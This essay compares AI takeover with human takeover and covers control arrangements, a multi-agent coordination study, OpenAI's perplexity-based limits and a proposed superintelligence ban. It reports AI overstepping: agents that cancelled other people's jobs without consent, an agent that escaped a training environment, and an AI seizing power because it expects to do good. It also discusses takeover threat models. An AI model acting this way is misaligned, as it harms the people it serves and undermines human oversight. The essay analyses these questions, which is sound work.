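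Most people would never seize power, and perhaps most AI systems wouldn't either, so Davidson compares the kind of human who would take over with the kind of AI that would. Both are probably worse than average, and the AI may be much worse, because a takeover would suggest that its training had failed. People also know far less about the values of future AI than about human values, so the worst AI could be far below average.

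An example with invented scores shows how this can reverse the comparison. Suppose a score of 0 means ruling about as well as a typical person. Of 100 people, 10 score −2, 80 score 0 and 10 score +2. Of 100 AI systems, 80 score +4 and 20 score −6. The average AI scores +2 and the average person 0. But if only those with negative scores seize power, the human ruler scores −2 and the AI ruler −6.

Davidson doubts that bad values are the main reason anyone would take over. He thinks respect for the law and other people's freedom matters more. An AI with excellent values might seize power because it expected to do good with it. If half of all AI rulers come from the bad fifth of systems, with an average score of −6, and the other half are a random sample of all systems, with an average score of 2, the average AI ruler scores (−6 + 2)/2 = −2, the same as the human.

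People who seize absolute power are also unusual. Davidson expects many of them to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and some to be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. Human rulers might also make more catastrophic mistakes, unless AI advised them. Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, though Forethought published this as a rough note.

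### Alien goals and extinction

Critics in LessWrong's discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thought Davidson was too confident that AI would care about things people recognise. Developers increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and a program rewards the ones that work. Systems trained this way have often learned goals their developers didn't want. Other kinds of training can also go wrong, as when an image classifier that was supposed to identify tumours learned to identify the rulers in the photographs. Researchers could work out what the classifier had learned, but the goals of a much more complex system might make no sense to anyone.

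The critics also argued that an AI ruler would be much more likely than a human ruler to cause human extinction, since almost no competent person wants that. Others replied that nobody has ever been powerful enough to test this. Conquerors have needed soldiers and workers, whereas a ruler with advanced AI could replace everyone with machines he liked better. The critics answered that people mostly want things from other humans, such as their love or fear. They added that extinction, unlike a brutal regime, is permanent.

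The last point seems to be the best reason to prefer a human ruler. It is weaker if the ruler never dies, or if loyal AI enforces his orders forever.

Davidson's evidence has also weakened since he wrote, as he warned it might. He expected developers to train future AI mostly on automated tasks such as programming, which would reward it for finishing work rather than for kindness. This kind of training can make a model much more capable. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had done about equally well in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. But o3 scored 149 on an index of capability and GPT-4o 127, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A system with a strong drive to finish tasks might not be cruel, but it could fill the future with things that people don't value. Davidson suggests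 training AI in simulated companies, where people would sometimes check how it treated colleagues and customers.

### Whether absolute power would improve a ruler

In 2026 some writers on AI safety argued that one person controlling an obedient superintelligence would probably rule well. They were responding to the more common view that such a ruler would treat everyone else terribly.

Supporters of the common view point out that people have usually been worse off the more power their ruler had over them. Leopold II, for example, was a good king to the Belgians but a horrific one to the Congolese, over whom he had far more power. A ruler with AI could still harm people whose labour he didn't need, as the early United States harmed Native Americans despite having little need for theirs. He might impose a religion or an ideology, or prefer creatures of his own design to the people who already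 existed. A wise AI might advise against this, but rulers like advisers who agree with them, and this one could choose an AI that always agreed.

The optimists reply that past rulers were greedy, frightened or badly informed. Leopold wanted rubber, and American settlers wanted land. In the Soviet Union under Khrushchev, the party chief of the Ryazan region promised to triple meat production and slaughtered so many animals that output collapsed in later years. A ruler with superintelligence would have accurate information, no rivals and more wealth than he could use. The optimists say that most people wish others more good than harm, so they would be generous if it required almost no sacrifice. They might also become kinder over centuries of complete safety. The optimists put the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1 to 10 percent, but are very unsure of that estimate.

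History is probably a poor guide to how a ruler who needs nothing from anyone would behave, but the claim that such a ruler would improve has much less support. People often change for the better because someone objects or something goes wrong, and this ruler could avoid both. Critics ask what would become of a three-year-old if an AI granted every wish the child had. If wealth led to generosity, rich countries would have much less homelessness than they do.

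Even the optimists would rather slow AI down, or build AI with good values of its own. They would choose a single ruler only if the alternative were a world where a great many people own extremely powerful AI.

### One owner or a thousand

Suppose 1,000 people and organisations each own an AI that could design a weapon able to kill most of humanity. Each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to use it in any year. The chance that at least one of them tries within ten years is:

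1 − 0.9999^(1,000 × 10) = 63%

If defenders stop 99 of every 100 attempts, the chance of disaster falls to about 1 percent, which is the lowest chance in the optimists' range for a single ruler. So the choice between one owner and many depends heavily on how good the defences are.

People who favour many owners of advanced AI expect defences to keep up with attacks. If someone used AI to design a virus, other people could use theirs to find a cure, and the police would have better drones than a lone assassin. People who favour few owners answer that defences would have to work against every kind of weapon, including ones nobody has thought of yet. They think that only near-total surveillance would be reliable enough, and that whoever ran it would have the concentrated power that spreading AI out was supposed to prevent.

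This argument for few owners applies only to AI that could invent such weapons or quickly build a much better AI. Its supporters mostly accept wide access to weaker models. The leading companies already take a middle way with the models they sell. They let many people use the models, but keep the only copies and block dangerous requests. This spreads the benefits quite widely and leaves the companies in control.

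### Five ways to arrange control

People who mainly fear an AI takeover tend to want few developers and strict limits, because each new project is another chance for something to go wrong. Those who mainly fear a human takeover tend to want many developers, shared access and checks on insiders who could misuse AI. Five common proposals protect people from different dangers.

| Arrangement | Whom it protects, and from what | What it leaves open |
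|---|---|---|
| One international project | Everyone, from a careless race between developers | Whoever controls the project could seize power |
| Rival companies | Customers and citizens, from a single dominant owner | Companies may race, and their own leaders could misuse AI |
| Open models | People whom a company or government would refuse to serve | Anyone can misuse them, and owners of more chips gain more |
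| Public ownership | People who own no capital, from losing their income | The government controls the AI |
| A ban | Everyone, from both kinds of takeover | Secret projects, and the loss of cures and other benefits |

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a strict version of the international project in 2023. Their Multinational AGI Consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its staff could take their time because they would have no legal competitors. But an international project can still be unequal. When governments founded the satellite organisation Intelsat in 1964, the American member started with about 61 percent of the ownership. If an AI project were set up the same way, countries with small stakes might share in the benefits but have little say in decisions.

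OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says competition between AI companies "helps prevent a concentration of power". It probably does, as long as no company gets far ahead, because customers can leave a company that treats them badly and each company can watch for rogue AI at the others. But competition doesn't stop a chief executive from secretly misusing the company's own best model, and it puts a company that delays a product to make it safer at a disadvantage.

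Open models spread power less than their supporters often suggest. By Epoch AI's method, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could do the work of 25 million people, or about 14 people per H100 chip. A family that bought one H100, for tens of thousands of dollars, could run a model as good as OpenAI's and have about 14 AI workers. If people shared all the world's AI chips equally, there would be roughly one AI worker for every 40 people. To give ordinary people real power, a government would have to spread computing power as well as models. Developers also can't take back an open model if it turns out to be dangerous.

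Public ownership of AI could take two forms. A public fund could hold shares in AI companies and pay everyone a dividend, as Alaska does with its oil revenue. This would share the gains but hardly affect who controls the systems. A government could instead own and run the systems itself, but voters would control them only while they could still remove the government. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how a state with that much AI could stop depending on its citizens. Public ownership is therefore more dangerous the weaker a country's courts and elections are.

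A ban is the only one of the five that deals directly with both takeovers, because both depend on the AI it would prohibit. Its supporters compare it to government limits on nuclear weapons and on the genetic engineering of humans. But if only some countries joined, the rest could gain a lead, and a long ban would lead to more deaths if advanced AI could have found cures for diseases.

Governments can combine these arrangements with checks on insiders. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing AI for secret loyalties and giving several institutions access to the most capable models, so that no executive or president has sole access. These checks would help under any arrangement, but seem most important for a single project, because nobody outside it could match its AI.

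### An agent for every person

Another way to share advanced AI would be to give each person an agent, an AI system that acts on their behalf. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested whether such agents work well together in 77 scenarios where people had to share something, such as a clinic's calendar or a food order with a spending limit. In some runs, a single agent, the coordinator, served everyone. In others, each person had their own agent, and the agents could usually message each other.

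The coordinator did better than separate agents in all four settings. In one of them, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Anthropic's Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, while separate agents achieved 30 percent when they could talk to each other and 7 percent when they couldn't. In larger groups, many agents never acted. With one of OpenAI's models, the share of agents that acted fell from 82 percent in groups of 4 to 25 percent in groups of 16.

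In an average run, agents using models from OpenAI or the Chinese company Alibaba cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without their consent about four to seven times. Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had better overall results than runs of the same scenario without it, so anyone who judged AI only by total output would have approved, even though some members of the group lost the use of the shared budget.

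The results seem to favour putting one AI in charge, but the coordinator in these tests had no owner and no reason to prefer one person to another. A real coordinator would have an owner, and Paliskara and colleagues did not test one that served its owner first. Their study shows the advantages of a fair central planner but can't show how to get one.

Fairly simple rules also removed much of the gap. At the clinic, separate Opus 5 agents got 70.5 percent of urgent patients seen on time without abandoning the patients whose appointments they had moved. This rose to 95.3 percent when the agents were told to book each urgent patient the same day, before ending the call, and to act on what relatives reported. The coordinator got 84.3 percent. In the shared food orders and bookings, agents often paid before reading each other's messages. Paliskara and colleagues reran cases that Opus 5 agents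 had failed, and blocked payment until the paying agent had read its messages. The agents then got 73 percent of these cases right, compared with 46 percent in reruns without the block.

In the computing task, appointing a leader helped at every group size, even though each researcher kept a separate agent. For groups of 4 and 8, a leader told to put the most valuable jobs first did better than the coordinator. This suggests that people can share AI widely without chaos if they agree on rules or a leader, much as they do without AI. But agents from different companies will often meet where nobody has the authority to set rules.

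### OpenAI's proposed limits

In late November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They want developers to agree on limits that can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

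*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if people can't understand it. That would be close to gradual disempowerment, and the AI's owners could lose control along with everyone else.

According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it or what would happen to those that didn't. The education researcher Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since Constantin reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment.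 But a voluntary pause by one company is very different from a limit enforced on all developers.

OpenAI suggests perplexity as a yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. If p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, then:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

A model that gave the right word a probability of 1/2 the first time and 1/8 the second has a perplexity of 4, equivalent on average to choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that publishing the company's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

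Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts the next word. People are bad at this task, so perplexity is an odd way to measure how far AI has surpassed them. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than humans. By this measure AI passed the individual threshold years ago, when it could do very little of people's work. A limit on perplexity would restrict AI relative to earlier AI, and somebody would still have to decide which level was too dangerous for humans.

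Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but pointed out that perplexity doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes in the second stage of training. For example, perplexity would have rated GPT-4o and o3 about equal. As Lorica summarises the reply, a limit would also encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the extra time to find better ways to train models. The push towards reinforcement learning is more worrying than the measurement problem, because Davidson feared that such training would make AI less kind. A limit meant to keep people in control could thus make an AI takeover worse if one happened.

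A perplexity limit might still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open models at a fixed perplexity have gained capability about half as fast as the best open models overall (95 percent confidence interval 35 to 75 percent). If that applied to the leading companies, progress that now takes one year would take about two. Ivanov treats this as the largest slowdown such a limit could achieve, because developers would put more effort into everything it didn't cover.

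The limit should also appeal to people who want many companies developing AI. Once the leading company reached it, the others could catch up, and no executive would have exclusive access to a far better model. But this would work only if the limit covered models that companies use privately and every serious competitor had agreed to it.

### Whose ability a ban would measure

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause the development of advanced AI. Reason magazine objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI.

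How much such a law would prohibit depends on whether it compares AI with one person or with everyone. A ban on AI that outperforms individual experts at some kinds of mental work would cover systems that millions of people already use. Those systems would remain legal if the ban covered only AI that outperforms all of humanity, but nobody knows how to test for that, and AI could take control well before then. Listing precursor traits partly avoids the problem, because a regulator can test for a trait without deciding which humans to compare the AI with. Casar has since made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority. That ban would need no comparison with humans, though a regulator would have to decide how much an AI may help build its successor.

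A ban on superintelligence would also do less to prevent a human takeover than an AI takeover. A group with enough obedient copies of an AI could seize a country even if the AI were only as good as the country's soldiers and officials.

### AI that refuses to help

Developers have begun to tell their models not to take part in such a seizure of power. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 tells it to refuse to help any person or group, including Anthropic, take power illegitimately. The reasoning resembles Forethought's argument that an AI that replaces the people a coup depends on should be able to refuse, as they could. Claude is supposed to consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains accountable to courts, elections or the press, and is acting openly. OpenAI's 2025 rules for its models similarly prohibited using them to erode participation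 in civic processes.

These rules could protect people from a company's customers, and perhaps from an executive who acts alone. They would protect people much less from the company as a whole, which writes the rules and could train another model without them. Anthropic's constitution already exempts some models built for special purposes. Outsiders would need to inspect the models that a company or an army uses, including those it doesn't sell.

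An AI that may refuse orders has to judge which orders are illegitimate, and it could judge wrongly. If it resisted people whenever it disagreed with them, a safeguard against a human takeover could lead to an AI takeover. Anthropic tries to prevent this by allowing Claude to refuse to take part, but not to lie, sabotage work or resist being shut down. Soldiers who put down their rifles can stop a coup without seizing power themselves, and this seems the right model for AI too. It works only if most of the AI systems in a country would refuse, since the plotters would otherwise use a different one.

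### Whether talk of the singularity serves the companies

Companies have made most of these rules and proposals themselves, so some critics distrust the whole discussion. Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, argues that talk of a coming singularity helps companies gain authority over society. Such talk presents AI as a force that develops by itself, although people with economic and political aims decide what to build. If the public believes the outcome is inevitable, it won't ask who chose it or who profits.

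Davis uses "singularity" to mean the merging of human minds with machines. He thinks it would make gods of mere mortals, or "some of us, anyway", and that its promoters want immortality for themselves and their companies. He complains that they never explain who would be allowed to join. He also fears that companies could escape the control of any government, for example on artificial islands in international waters. The result would be an individual singularity in which companies and their owners lived forever and were not subject to the law.

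Davis underestimated the technology. In 2021 he called general AI a distant and speculative possibility and compared its forecasters to a preacher who kept postponing the end of the world. Musk has similarly pushed back his predicted dates, but AI has since solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. A claim can be true even if someone profits from it, and some of the most alarming warnings come from people who want AI companies to stop.

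His point about inevitability has held up better. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) acknowledges that widespread flourishing is not guaranteed, and OpenAI's proposal for limits treats the pace of AI as something people can choose. But AI companies would make many of those choices themselves. They suggest the measure, publish their own scores and judge when their safeguards are adequate. Limits they designed could also keep out new competitors. In *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, O’Shei (2026) adds that many workers have little choice even now, because programmers who refuse to use AI can lose their jobs to colleagues who use it.

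OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* held that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, but admitted that the company didn't yet know how to design a process for this. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal again leaves society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. No institution yet exists through which all of humanity could make that decision, and until one does, a few companies and governments will make it for everyone else.
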